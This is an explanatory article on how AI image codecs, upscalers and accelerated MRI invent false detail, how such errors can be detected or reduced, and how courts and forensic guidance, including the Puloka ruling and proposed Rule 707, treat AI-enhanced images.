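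Faster scans have substantial benefits. Halving the scan time, as in the study of 26 patients, in principle lets one machine scan twice as many people, not counting the time spent positioning them. UCLA Radiology (2025) reported in its own newsletter that accelerated scans with Deep Resolve gave images at least as clear as slower conventional ones. Its director of MRI operations called the technology "a win-win", with no loss of resolution or quality. That seems hard to reconcile with the weaker detail that Hakim and colleagues saw in parts of the brain, but the time saving is easier to accept. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) also lists greater comfort, shorter waiting lists, lower costs and environmental benefits, and Siemens Healthineers add that short scans make MRI possible for patients who can't tolerate long ones.

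Faster scans can also be more accurate. A patient in pain may not lie still through a long scan, and movement blurs the image or fills it with ghostly copies of the same structure, which can hide a real lesion. Without a fast scan, that patient often gets a spoiled slow one or none. Haller places the risk of invented or disappearing lesions mainly at very high acceleration, so a hospital could keep much of the benefit by speeding its scans up less. But a moderate setting may not be safe either, since the false vessel in the fastMRI challenge appeared at a quarter of the usual measurements. Radiologists can usually see ghosting from movement, and the hospital can repeat the scan, whereas the false changes in the temporal lobes appeared in images that looked better than the standard ones.

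## Can false detail be detected or prevented?

The false changes in the temporal lobes were discovered because the same patients had other scans. Someone who receives a compressed photograph or an enlarged licence plate usually has nothing to compare it with. Hofer wrote in February 2026 that there was no reliable way to detect or prevent miscompressions. Some methods can detect some invented detail without the original, and others make it less likely, but the most convincing errors are the hardest to detect.

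### Why quality scores miss a wrong digit

Developers usually judge a decoder with scores that compare its output with the original. Users can't calculate such a score, but a codec's encoder could, because it still has the original when it writes the file. Hofer and Böhme suggest a detector that would filter out misleading pictures, compress them again at a higher bitrate or warn the viewer. An encoder could run such a detector before anyone deletes the original, but the most common scores hardly change when a digit is wrong, so it would need a more sensitive one.

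Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared error of the pixels. In the earlier calculation, a wrong digit in a 2040×1365-pixel photograph raised that error from 65 to about 66, which lowered PSNR by 0.07 dB. Making the whole photograph three brightness levels lighter, which few people would notice, would lower PSNR by about 0.56 dB.

SSIM compares the pictures within small windows, typically 11 pixels wide, and averages the results. A digit 15 pixels wide and 20 high overlaps about 750 of the photograph's 2.8 million windows. Even if the similarity in all 750 fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall by less than 0.0003.

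LPIPS compares features that a trained network computes from each picture. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) explain in *HalluGen* that it also averages over the whole picture, and that its features come from a network trained on everyday photographs, so it favours sharpness over correct content. A crisp but false 8 may therefore score better than a smeared but correct 6. In their examples from brain scans and photographs of industrial parts, all three scores rated pictures with false content above slightly blurred but correct ones.

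Testing a score properly requires images in which the locations of the false details are known, and people can't label them reliably. When two experts marked invented areas in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues therefore built a program that inserts false details into reconstructed brain scans. It runs a diffusion decoder as usual but pushes the result away from the truth in one to three small patches. Some of the inserted details conflict with the recorded data and others fit it. Two experts shown a mixture of altered and ordinary reconstructions told them apart 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

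The table gives the probability that a score rates a clean picture above one with false details, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the last column, the researchers labelled 300 outputs of three existing restoration networks by hand.

| Score | False details that conflict with the data | False details that fit the data | Real network outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
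| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE (with DINOv3 features) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SHAFE, Kim and colleagues' own score, also compares features, but it weights patch i in proportion to exp(δᵢ/τ), where δᵢ is the difference between the two pictures in that patch and τ is a constant. Suppose that 99 patches differ by 0.05 and one patch, with the wrong digit, differs by 0.8. The plain average is 0.058, barely above the 0.05 of a picture without the error. With τ = 0.1, the weighted average is 0.76. SHAFE's performance also depends on which network computes the features. With an older network, ResNet50, it reached only 0.58 on the real outputs, the same as PSNR.

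Models that can describe pictures may be better at noticing a change of meaning. *Hallucination Score* (2025) gives GPT-4o the small picture, the enlarged one and the original, and has it rate the invented content. For 276 enlarged pictures, each rated by 11 people, the model's scores correlated well with the human ratings. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, object that the language model may hallucinate too, which would distort the score. *VHA* (2026) uses visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture.

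An encoder could check text more simply by running text recognition on the picture before and after compression and comparing the results. This would probably have caught the false telephone number, since Google's software read the wrong digits as clearly as people did. But an upscaler or a medical scanner never has an original to compare against, so it needs a different check.

### Comparing the output with the recorded data

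The consistency check described earlier needs no original, but it catches only details that conflict with the recorded data. Kim and colleagues measured the mean squared mismatch with the data inside the altered patches of their brain scans. It was 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions and 0.039 for details designed to conflict with the data, which a check could easily catch. For details designed to fit the data, it was 0.003. These false pictures therefore matched the data better than the ordinary ones, even though their image error was nearly twice as large (0.041 against 0.022).

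They also trained a network to detect false details from the output and the recorded data, without the original. Given one picture with false details and one without, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time when the details conflicted with the data and 77% when they fitted it. It may have done better than chance in the second case because some pictures that fit the data are less plausible than others. It may also have learned to recognise traces specific to the program that inserted the details. The figure was 73% on the 300 real outputs, which is high enough to help choose pictures to inspect but too low to rule out false details in any one picture.

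Nobody has yet built an equivalent for neural codecs specifically to detect changed meaning. Hofer and Böhme released the SCLIC labels partly so that others could train one. They point to an existing detector for JPEG AI, trained on 47,000 images in which people had marked compression artefacts of all kinds. They warn that removing only the obvious artefacts could make a picture look more trustworthy while the false details remained.

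### Disagreement maps

A diffusion decoder starts from random noise, so a user can run it many times on the same data and map where the results differ. For the smudge that is a 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise an 8, ten runs of an ideal decoder would include both digits 99.4% of the time. The map would then show a bright patch on the stroke that distinguishes them.

The method depends on the decoder's probabilities being accurate. If a decoder had learned from its training set that 99% of such smudges were 8s, all ten runs would show an 8 in about 90% of cases, whatever the true digit was. In those cases, the map would be blank there even if the 8 was wrong. Iagaru and colleagues warn that without a guarantee that the decoder stays within the true range of images, measuring its disagreement can make a hallucination look like a confident result.

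They also altered a satellite image in a way that barely changed its low-resolution version, treated the altered image as the truth, and ran a diffusion upscaler to get 11 reconstructions. For one scene, they had to set four aside before the other seven all lay close to the false, unaltered image. In another example, all 11 lay close to it, so agreement among the runs would have been misleading.

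An uncertainty map can also highlight detail that doesn't matter. Each run may generate different blades of grass, so a lawn can look as uncertain as a licence plate.

### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a decoder's past errors, instead of the decoder's own estimate, to measure uncertainty. Developers run the decoder on a calibration set of pictures whose originals they have, then use the errors to set error margins for new pictures. Li and colleagues apply this to wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe the coarse and fine detail at each place in a picture. They start with a rough margin for each coefficient and adjust it until it would have covered the true value often enough in the calibration set.

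With 99 calibration pictures and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the margin must cover the truth in 90 of them. Suppose that a new picture comes from the same source. Its error, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. In general, with N calibration pictures and an allowed miss rate of α, the true miss rate lies between

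α − 1/(N + 1) and α

This holds for any network and any type of image, and the user doesn't need the original version of the new picture. Cohen and colleagues note that developers don't have to retrain the decoder either.

The margins are guaranteed only for images from the same kind of source as those used to calibrate them, so margins calibrated on plates filmed by day carry no guarantee at night. The plate reader that did well on synthetic plates but failed on most filmed cars shows how much a change of source can matter. An investigator with video from an unfamiliar camera usually has no originals to recalibrate the margins.

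The guarantee is also an average over pictures. Suppose 5% of the calibration pictures have the 6-or-8 smudge in a certain place and the rest have plain wall there. A decoder that always draws a 6 gets 40% of the smudges wrong, which is only 2% of all the pictures. A narrow margin can therefore satisfy the 10% limit and still miss every 8, unless the rough margin was already wider for characters than for walls. Even a wide margin shows only that a pixel could be light or dark, so the reader has to work out that the alternatives are a 6 and an 8.

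Li and colleagues use the margins to score decoders by how far the true coefficients fall outside them. This step does need the originals, so it is more useful to developers choosing between decoders than to someone checking a single photograph. In their tests on galaxy images and enlarged photographs, decoders with similar accuracy could differ in how much they hallucinated.

### Searching for a second explanation

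Iagaru and colleagues propose two procedures that look for another realistic picture that would have produced the same data. Their first is a search through a collection of images, and it does not involve the decoder at all:

1. Run the forward model on every image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose data match the new record to within the noise.
3. Find the two kept images that are farthest apart, either overall or within a chosen region.
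4. Have a person look at both and judge whether the difference matters.

Suppose the forward model averages pairs of pixels, the recorded value is 150 and the noise is less than 5. If the collection contains the pairs (100, 200), (140, 160), (150, 150) and (90, 110), the first three match. Of these, (100, 200) and (150, 150) are the farthest apart, at a distance of about 71, so any decoder's output must be at least 35 away from one of them.

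A pair like this proves that the record is ambiguous. If the search finds no matching images, the result is inconclusive, because the collection may lack the other picture.

Iagaru and colleagues tried the search on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which an upscaler enlarges from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. They had only 179 images with their shrunken versions, too few for two whole scenes to match. But each shrunken pixel depends only on the ground close to it, so they cut the images into squares of 16×16 pixels, which shrink to 4×4. This gave them more than 160,000 squares and many matches. In one place, the data fitted both forest and farmland. They acknowledge that a field in the middle of a forest is unlikely, but the small picture does not rule it out. The upscaler's worst error on these squares was often close to the lowest possible value, half the distance between the two candidates,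 which suggests that it was producing a blurred image in between.

The search found no such pair in the fastMRI brain scans. Nobody knew the right noise level, so the researchers inspected by eye the slices with the most similar measurements and also reconstructed them with the U-Net. The reconstructions showed details that belonged to one slice and not the other, so the measurements distinguished them. Cutting the slices into squares would not help in the same way, because every MRI measurement depends on the whole slice.

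### Pasting in a detail

The second procedure tests one detail in one reconstruction. A radiologist might want to know whether the decoder could have missed a cyst, or an analyst whether a building in an enlarged satellite image is real. The steps are:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and is consistent with the data.
2. Take the detail from another image, move it to the place in question, and calculate how it would change the reconstruction there. To test whether a detail could be false, use a plain area instead.
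3. Project this change onto the null space, which removes every part of it that would have altered the data.
4. Add what remains to the reconstruction and blend the edges.

Suppose the data contain only the average of each pair of pixels, and the change would make the left pixel 30 units brighter and the right one 10. The average would rise by 20, which would have shown up in the data, so the projection subtracts 20 from each pixel's change and leaves +10 and −10. A reconstructed pair of (150, 150) becomes (160, 140), which still averages 150. If the change would brighten both pixels by 20, the projection removes all of it.

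If the result looks realistic but means something different, the user cannot tell from the data which version is true. If the detail breaks up or hardly changes the picture, it would have shown up in the data, so the user can trust the reconstruction on that point. Blending the edges changes the data slightly, usually by no more than the noise.

In one satellite scene, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition. The change survived the projection almost intact, so nobody could tell their condition from the small picture. In another scene, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the projection only blurred them. The data contained too much information about the houses, so any consistent decoder would have to put something similar there. The brain scan examples described earlier, with the pineal cyst and the larger mass, were tests of the same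 kind.

The researchers also ran a larger test on the brain scans. The ventricle, a fluid-filled space at the centre of the brain, is nearly always in the same place, so they could swap ventricles between scans automatically. They generated 2,000 pairs and kept 1,686 after removing those whose data or reconstructions did not match well enough. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was of the same order as the difference between the two versions. Its output usually matched neither ventricle, but was rarely close to the halfway point that would have minimised the worst error.

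Pasting can only test details that somebody thinks of. It also requires a known, linear forward model, so it cannot be used on neural codecs, whose encoders are nonlinear, or on phones whose makers do not publish their processing. For a hospital scanner or a satellite, it is still the most informative of these tests because it shows the user a specific alternative.

### More bits for text and faces

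Codecs have a remedy that upscalers lack, because their encoders can store more information about the parts of an image that matter. The JPEG AI standard lets an encoder give more bits to chosen regions of interest. For example, the crop with the telephone number covers 0.41% of its photograph. Storing that crop at 11.90 bpp, the rate for lossless compression of the whole photograph, and leaving the rest at 0.46 bpp would make the file only about 10% larger.

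Hofer and Böhme recommend testing whether this feature prevents miscompressions. It would do so only if the encoder could predict where they were likely to occur. Programs can already find most faces and printed text, but they would be less likely to mark the wind sock that JPEG AI removed or the bag that changed colour.

Hofer and Böhme also describe a codec by Zhou and colleagues for pictures of computer screens. It identifies important regions and gives them more weight in the training loss, which directs more bits to them and helps preserve text. Screen text has clean edges and plain backgrounds, so the method may work less well on a distant street sign. Hofer and Böhme call for tests on ordinary photographs.

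### Decoders that invent less

A codec can also vary how much detail it invents from one part of a picture to another. Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, argue that almost any realistic grass will do in a photograph of a lawn, but that small text must stay as it was. They collected 5,408 choices between pictures from a codec trained on squared error and pictures from one with adversarial training. They then trained a classifier to predict from the original which version people would prefer, and used its prediction, w, in the loss for a new codec called ConHa. In simplified notation the loss is

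λ·r(y) + d(x, x′) + β·w·[LPIPS(x, x′) − log D(x′, y)]

Training mainly rewards accuracy for text, small faces and straight lines, where w is low, and gives more weight to realism for grass, skin and cloth, where w is high. The trained codec processes each area according to its surroundings, so one picture can have little invented detail in its lettering and much more in its grass.

In a study with 40 participants and 1,531 comparisons, people preferred ConHa to HiFiC at all three file sizes. When the researchers gave every image the same average weight, most of the advantage disappeared, so most of the gain came from adapting to the content. But the study measured preference, and nobody counted how many digits or faces changed. Caution around text makes a blurred digit more likely than a false one, but it doesn't make the text legible.

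An earlier codec by Agustsson and colleagues, as Aczel and Wattenhofer describe it, lets the viewer choose how much realistic detail the decoder adds across the whole picture. At the lowest setting, the picture stays faithful but blurry. A careful user could decode the same picture at the lowest and highest settings and distrust any digit legible only in the more realistic version. Aczel and Wattenhofer argue, however, that most users want convenience and may not know how much invention they would accept.

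Later work on upscaling has tried to reward correct meaning during training. *Hallucination Score* found that features from two image-recognition networks, DINO and CLIP, matched its ratings most closely, and suggests using them to reduce hallucinations. Developers could also add SHAFE to a training loss. Both would penalise a wrong digit more than squared error does, but as with the weighted loss for licence plates, a higher penalty can't add information missing from the small picture.

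Jin and colleagues changed the decoder's procedure without retraining its network. Their Robust Prior Update (RPU) modifies a widely used diffusion method called DPS. At each step of DPS, the network calculates a move towards a realistic picture. RPU first takes a small step in the opposite direction, calculates the network's move from there, and applies that move to the original position. This is meant to make the move more cautious and less dependent on the exact starting point. The rule for the data update is unchanged, but RPU needs more computation because it calculates extra moves.

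RPU was tested on 1,000 photographs of faces. In the hardest task, a square covering about a quarter of each picture was missing. RPU raised PSNR from 19.72 to 20.40 dB, or about 14% less squared error. FID, the realism score, worsened from 45.44 to 50.35, as the tradeoff between accuracy and realism would predict.

Three readers also compared RPU and DPS on every picture, once without the original and once with it. The table shows the number of pictures for which most readers preferred RPU, most preferred DPS, or there was no majority.

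| Task | Without the original: RPU / DPS / neither | With the original: RPU / DPS / neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in a missing square | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Removing motion blur | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

Jin and colleagues report that readers preferred RPU in 91.9% of cases for the missing square, but this counts only the 74 pictures where a majority favoured one method. RPU was preferred in 68 of them, or 6.8% of all the pictures. On a broader set of photographs with Gaussian blur, readers preferred RPU by 8 to 3 with 989 undecided, a difference that could easily be chance. The blur results also show how hard it is to judge a face without the original. Readers had no clear preference until they saw the true face, and then they favoured RPU by 25 to 4 and 23 to 5.

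RPU is a modest improvement where the data constrain the reconstruction least. It doesn't mark the false details that remain, and it can't determine whether the smudge was a 6 or an 8.

### Simple measures and the case for sharp pictures

The safest measure is to keep the original. For the photograph with the telephone number, this takes about 26 times as much space as the HiFiC copy. An archive could save space by keeping untouched crops of text and faces instead of the whole original, but as with regions of interest, it might overlook something. Upscaling software can easily keep its input, because the small picture takes less space than the enlarged one.

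A higher bitrate makes errors rarer, as the SCLIC counts showed, but doesn't guarantee an accurate picture. Among pictures that contained errors, Hofer and Böhme found considerable overlap between the low and high settings in the proportion of the picture affected.

Decoders could also leave uncertain areas blurred. Cohen and colleagues encourage practitioners to consider putting safety before appearance. Blurring works well for a digit, because the reader can see that a smeared digit is uncertain, but less well for a small object like the wind sock, which blurring can erase.

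Software could label the areas it has reconstructed, in addition to marking the file as processed. With only a general label, like the one on the Pixel's zoomed photographs, a viewer can't tell whether to doubt the brickwork or the street sign. Cohen and colleagues mention conformal masks, which highlight uncertain regions of a restored picture and could be used to label specific areas. The masks would have the same weakness as the margins they are based on, and an unmarked false digit might look even more trustworthy beside areas marked as doubtful.

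Designers of generative codecs can reply that people like sharp pictures and that most invented detail does no harm. Viewers preferred HiFiC to a conventional codec that used more than twice as many bits, and the wrong blades of grass in a holiday photograph mislead nobody. Blurring all uncertain detail would spoil many pictures to prevent errors that, by Hofer's estimate, affect around 0.1% of pixels.

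The preferences that Aczel and Wattenhofer collected support only part of this reply. People favoured invented detail in grass, skin and cloth, but for text, small faces and straight lines they tended to prefer the codec that did not invent detail, even though its pictures were blurrier.

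## What does this mean for forensic work and for courts?

The leading court ruling on video sharpened by a trained network is State v. Puloka, a triple-murder case in King County, Washington. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the 2021 shooting on an iPhone, and the blurred, low-resolution recording was already in evidence. Joshua Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers also wanted to show the jury a clearer version, which their expert had made with Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaling program, and Adobe Premiere Pro. Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the enhanced version on 29 March 2024.

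### The two experts in Puloka

CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* summarises the testimony. The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He told the court that Topaz had made objects sharper and better defined, with smoother edges than the "blocky" ones in the source video. He did not know which videos the program's networks were trained on or whether they used generative AI, and he agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

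The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. Fredericks said that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16 and changed the shapes and colours of objects. According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Fredericks also said that the program had added information to the original images and removed information from them.

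Topaz also removed the record of how the phone had compressed the video. Compressed video stores some frames complete and builds the others from changes between neighbouring frames. An analyst who knows which frames are complete can often tell whether the camera recorded a dark shape in someone's hand at that moment or the file carried it over from another frame. Nobody can do this analysis on Topaz's output, because Topaz writes new frames.

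The 16-fold increase in pixels is a weaker objection to Topaz than it sounds. The width and height each grew about four times, so the jury would have seen 15 new pixels for every recorded one. But bicubic enlargement by the same factor adds just as many, and Fredericks accepted it as a standard forensic method. Bicubic enlargement computes the new pixels with a published formula, so a second analyst with different software gets much the same picture. Topaz relies on a prior learned from videos that neither expert could identify. Resch suggests that defence lawyers ask opposing experts about the 15 added pixels, but that question is fair only if they also ask what the program based them on.

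### Whose acceptance counts

McCullough applied the Frye test, named after a 1923 federal appeals ruling. It requires the party offering a new scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the judge considered AI video enhancement a novel technique, so the defence had to show that it was generally accepted.

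Much then depended on which community was relevant. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* points out that film-makers use Topaz widely. The defence would have had a much better chance if their acceptance had counted, but McCullough chose forensic video analysts. He found that they had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

Choosing video analysts over film-makers is easy to defend, because film-makers want pictures that look good, and a more realistic picture can be less certain. One could also argue for consulting the computer scientists who measure how often such networks are wrong, since they probably know more about invented detail than most video analysts do. But acceptance by any group doesn't measure a method's errors. A court that relies on acceptance can admit a familiar method whose error rate nobody knows and exclude a new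 one that researchers have tested thoroughly.

McCullough also excluded the video under two of Washington's rules of evidence. One requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful, and the other lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the enhanced version "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He expected a long dispute about the software, a "trial within a trial".

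The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. On 21 June the court sentenced him to life without parole. Nobody can say whether the enhanced version would have changed the verdict. The defence still had a second expert, Matt Nodel, who could base his testimony on the original video.

### How far the ruling reaches

A trial court's ruling on what evidence a jury may see applies to one case, and other judges don't have to follow it, though they may find its reasoning persuasive. McCullough's decision also depended on what the defence presented, which included no validation tests, no scientific publications on the reliability of such enhancement in forensic work, and no appeal decisions approving it. A party with a well-tested program and an expert who understood it would have a stronger case.

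Most American courts, including the federal ones, have replaced Frye with the more flexible Daubert standard. Under Daubert, general acceptance is only one factor. The judge can also consider whether the technique has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether standards govern its use. Appeal courts overturn these decisions only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges could rule in opposite ways on the same software and both rulings could stand.

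Resch, writing for defence lawyers in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*, knew of no published American decision that had approved video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence, and of no appeal court that had reversed the Puloka ruling. Juries may still have seen such video, because trial judges publish few of their decisions and a lawyer who does not realise that software has redrawn a picture has no reason to object. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to eventually accept similar technology as it improves.

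Courts have long dealt with conventional image enhancement. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Relating to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* lists United States v. Fisher, a 2022 Montana decision that admitted enhanced still images as duplicates because they accurately reproduced the original. Resch argues that a generative upscaler's output cannot be a duplicate because it replaces recorded detail with predicted detail. If a judge agrees, the party offering the image has to defend the method that produced it. Resch advises lawyers challenging such an image to make clear that they don't object to the original recording, since otherwise the other side can produce the original and claim that the dispute is over.

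### What forensic guidance asks for

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) is an American body whose members include federal, state and local agencies that examine video. Its guidance is voluntary, but experts cite it in court, as Fredericks did. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* accept any change to an image if the examiner keeps the original, works on a copy, records the steps and presents the result as a processed image. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis*, which a newer version replaced in December 2025, adds that the examiner should compare hashes of the original and the copy before starting. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel would almost certainly change it.

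For programs that learn from data, SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis* also calls for tests on reference data with known answers.

| Requirement | What the examiner does | Difficulty with a consumer upscaler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original kept | Works on a copy and checks that it is identical | None, if the user saves the input |
| Steps documented | Records the order and settings of every process | The settings do not reveal why the network drew a particular detail |
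| Result reproducible | Lets a comparably trained person repeat the work | The maker may update the network, and some networks start from random noise |
| Error rate known | Counts false positives and false negatives on reference data | Resch found no public forensic tests of such programs |

A picture can meet the first three requirements and still be inaccurate. If an examiner saves the network's version, its settings and any random starting noise, a second examiner can reproduce the output exactly, including a false digit. Reproducibility lets the other side examine the method and run its own tests, but only the error rate shows how far to trust the result.

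SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* tells practitioners to be "cautious" with machine-learning enlargement, because other people may struggle to identify and repeat the steps, but does not prohibit it. The document dates from September 2022, and SWGDE still listed that version as current in August 2026. It also describes a dispute over simpler processing in the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin. Prosecutors wanted to enlarge a picture by pinching the screen of an iPad, and the judge sustained an objection because nobody had explained to the jury how the tablet filled in the new pixels.

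The guidance on video analysis does not cover pictures that police use only as leads, such as images for a wanted poster. This is a large gap, because leads determine whom the police investigate. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, warns that officers may use AI enhancement to find a suspect and never mention it in their reports. The prosecution might then present only conventional evidence, and the defence would not know that the investigation had begun with a picture that might be wrong.

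Invented detail can mislead a facial recognition search, for example when police enhance a face from a security camera and then search a mugshot database for candidates. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that enhancement can give high scores to the wrong people. In one of its examples, a search with the original picture returned the right person with a low score, and a search with the sharpened picture did not return that person at all. The document permits such tools only with extreme caution and requires examiners to compare any candidate with the original picture. That removes one source of error, but it does not help if the right person is missing from the list. The original may also be too blurred to rule out a wrong candidate returned by the enhanced search.

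England and Wales have gone further by making standards for forensic work a legal requirement. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Image Enhancement and Image Comparison* (2019) responded to reports that imaging experts were giving opinions outside their field and comparison experts were misunderstanding artefacts. It required opinion evidence to rest on sound science and to state its limitations and margin of uncertainty. It also distinguished knowing how to enhance a video from being qualified to say what the video shows, which the Puloka defence might have confused.

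The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) covers the recovery and processing of security-camera footage and specialist video work. It is a statutory code, and its second version came into force on 2 October 2025. It applies to anyone who does this work for the criminal justice system, including police officers without "forensic" in their job titles. Organisations need valid methods and competent staff, and the regulator, unlike SWGDE, can investigate them, issue compliance notices and seek injunctions.

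### The case for tested tools

There is a good argument against excluding trained networks altogether. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* says that most recent progress in image enhancement and analysis has come from AI, and that using AI is acceptable in some contexts under tight safeguards. The licence-plate experiments showed that a picture people can't read may still contain usable evidence. Refusing to use that evidence also leads to errors, because investigators may miss the right person or keep pursuing the wrong one.

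*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that a *latent diffusion* model, which works on a compact description of a picture instead of its pixels, raised face recognition accuracy on degraded images from 29.1% to 84.5%. This is compatible with NIST's example, since a method can help on average and still fail badly on one face. But 15.5% of the answers were still wrong, and average accuracy does not measure how often a search confidently matches an innocent person when the real offender is not in the database.

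A tested program could also help defendants. Suppose a plate reader produces a list of possible numbers, and in tests on similar footage the right number is missing from the list 2% of the time. Prosecutors say the car in a video belonged to the defendant, but the defendant's number is not on the list. The number would be missing 2% of the time if the car was the defendant's and nearly every time if it was someone else's, so its absence favours the defence by about 50 to 1. If the other evidence had put the odds that the car was the defendant's at 9 to 1, they would fall to 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%.

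The calculation depends on the 2%. Without tests, nobody would know whether the missing number was strong evidence or a routine failure of the program. The tests also have to be large enough. A program that makes no mistakes on 100 pictures could still have an error rate of 3%, because such a program would pass that test about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 pictures without a mistake.

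The test pictures must resemble those in the case, with similar cameras, lighting, distance and compression. The German plate reader described earlier did well on synthetic plates but badly on filmed cars, so a test on the wrong material can mislead. SWGDE's overview of AI recommends keeping records of software versions, because the results of testing one version may not apply to the next. It also suggests that access to the training images may be useful, since they strongly affect the results.

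A list of plate numbers is easier to test than an enhanced picture, because each reading is either right or wrong. A picture shows the jury many things at once, such as a face, the position of a hand and whether the hand holds a phone or a gun. An error rate for letters doesn't measure how accurately a program reconstructs hands. Resch points out that nobody has published error rates for faces, clothing or weapons in the output of these consumer programs. An enhanced version of the whole Puloka video would have needed separate tests for every detail on which either side relied.

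The program must also be able to give no answer, because no amount of testing can enable it to distinguish two scenes that left the same data. Under SWGDE's guidance on video analysis, "inconclusive" may be the only appropriate response. Some methods avoid the problem by not using learned detail. In at least two criminal cases, experts used video super-resolution to help convict offenders, and they considered it essential that their method could not add realistic false details.

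### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts have a rule for expert witnesses, Rule 702, but it does not clearly apply when someone offers a program's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for those courts, has proposed a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. It published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Under the revised text, evidence that is a product of AI, comes without an expert witness and would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it would have to meet four conditions:

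1. It will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The offering party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under the draft note accompanying the rule, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the evidence, although tests showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation.

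Neither the draft rule nor its note mentions enhanced images, so it is uncertain whether the rule would cover them. The definition of AI includes systems that make predictions, and a network that draws an 8 where the camera recorded a smudge is making a prediction. If a human examiner redrew the smudge as an 8 and told the jury that this was the true digit, the court would treat it as expert opinion. By that reasoning, the rule would cover an upscaled frame.

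A party could reply that the frame is only a clearer copy of a photograph and contains no opinion. That reply would be more persuasive for a picture from a phone that enhances every photograph automatically. The owner would testify that the picture shows what happened, as photographers do, and nobody might think to ask what the phone's software had added. The rule would have changed little in Puloka even if it had applied in Washington's courts, because the defence called an expert, and federal judges already have Rule 702 for expert testimony.

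Some commenters on the first version thought a rule was premature and wanted to see how AI developed, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, too broad, and the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. Some wanted to require an expert every time, and others thought that good validation tests should be enough. The revised text is a compromise between these positions.

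On 7 May 2026 the committee chose to present the revised draft rule to technology experts and specialists in AI and law at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether any amendment was necessary. It decided against releasing the draft for another round of comment, which the rule would need before adoption.

At the same meeting, the committee planned to discuss a second draft, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. A party who alleged that an item had been fabricated "in whole or in part" by generative AI would first have to present evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The definition of generative AI could include an upscaler, but the draft is poorly suited to invented detail. Someone who enhances a picture in good faith is not trying to fabricate anything, and the opposing party may have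 no evidence of a false detail unless the original survives. The committee has so far held this draft back because courts have seen few deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents reported dealing with the issue.

### When the original already contains invented detail

All of this guidance assumes that an unenhanced original exists. If a camera or messaging app used a neural codec, even the first saved file would depend on the decoder's prior. An examiner could keep that file untouched, document every later step and still present a false digit. Messaging apps commonly compress the videos they send. The video in Puloka came from Snapchat, according to Duane Morris, though nothing suggests that Snapchat used a neural codec.

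SWGDE's guidelines on image processing say that images intended for analysis should not undergo lossy compression, but investigators rarely control how a witness's phone saves its pictures. The guidelines also warn that a file's format does not reveal its history. Someone could save a JPEG AI picture in a lossless format and pass it on, and the new file would look like an unusually good original.

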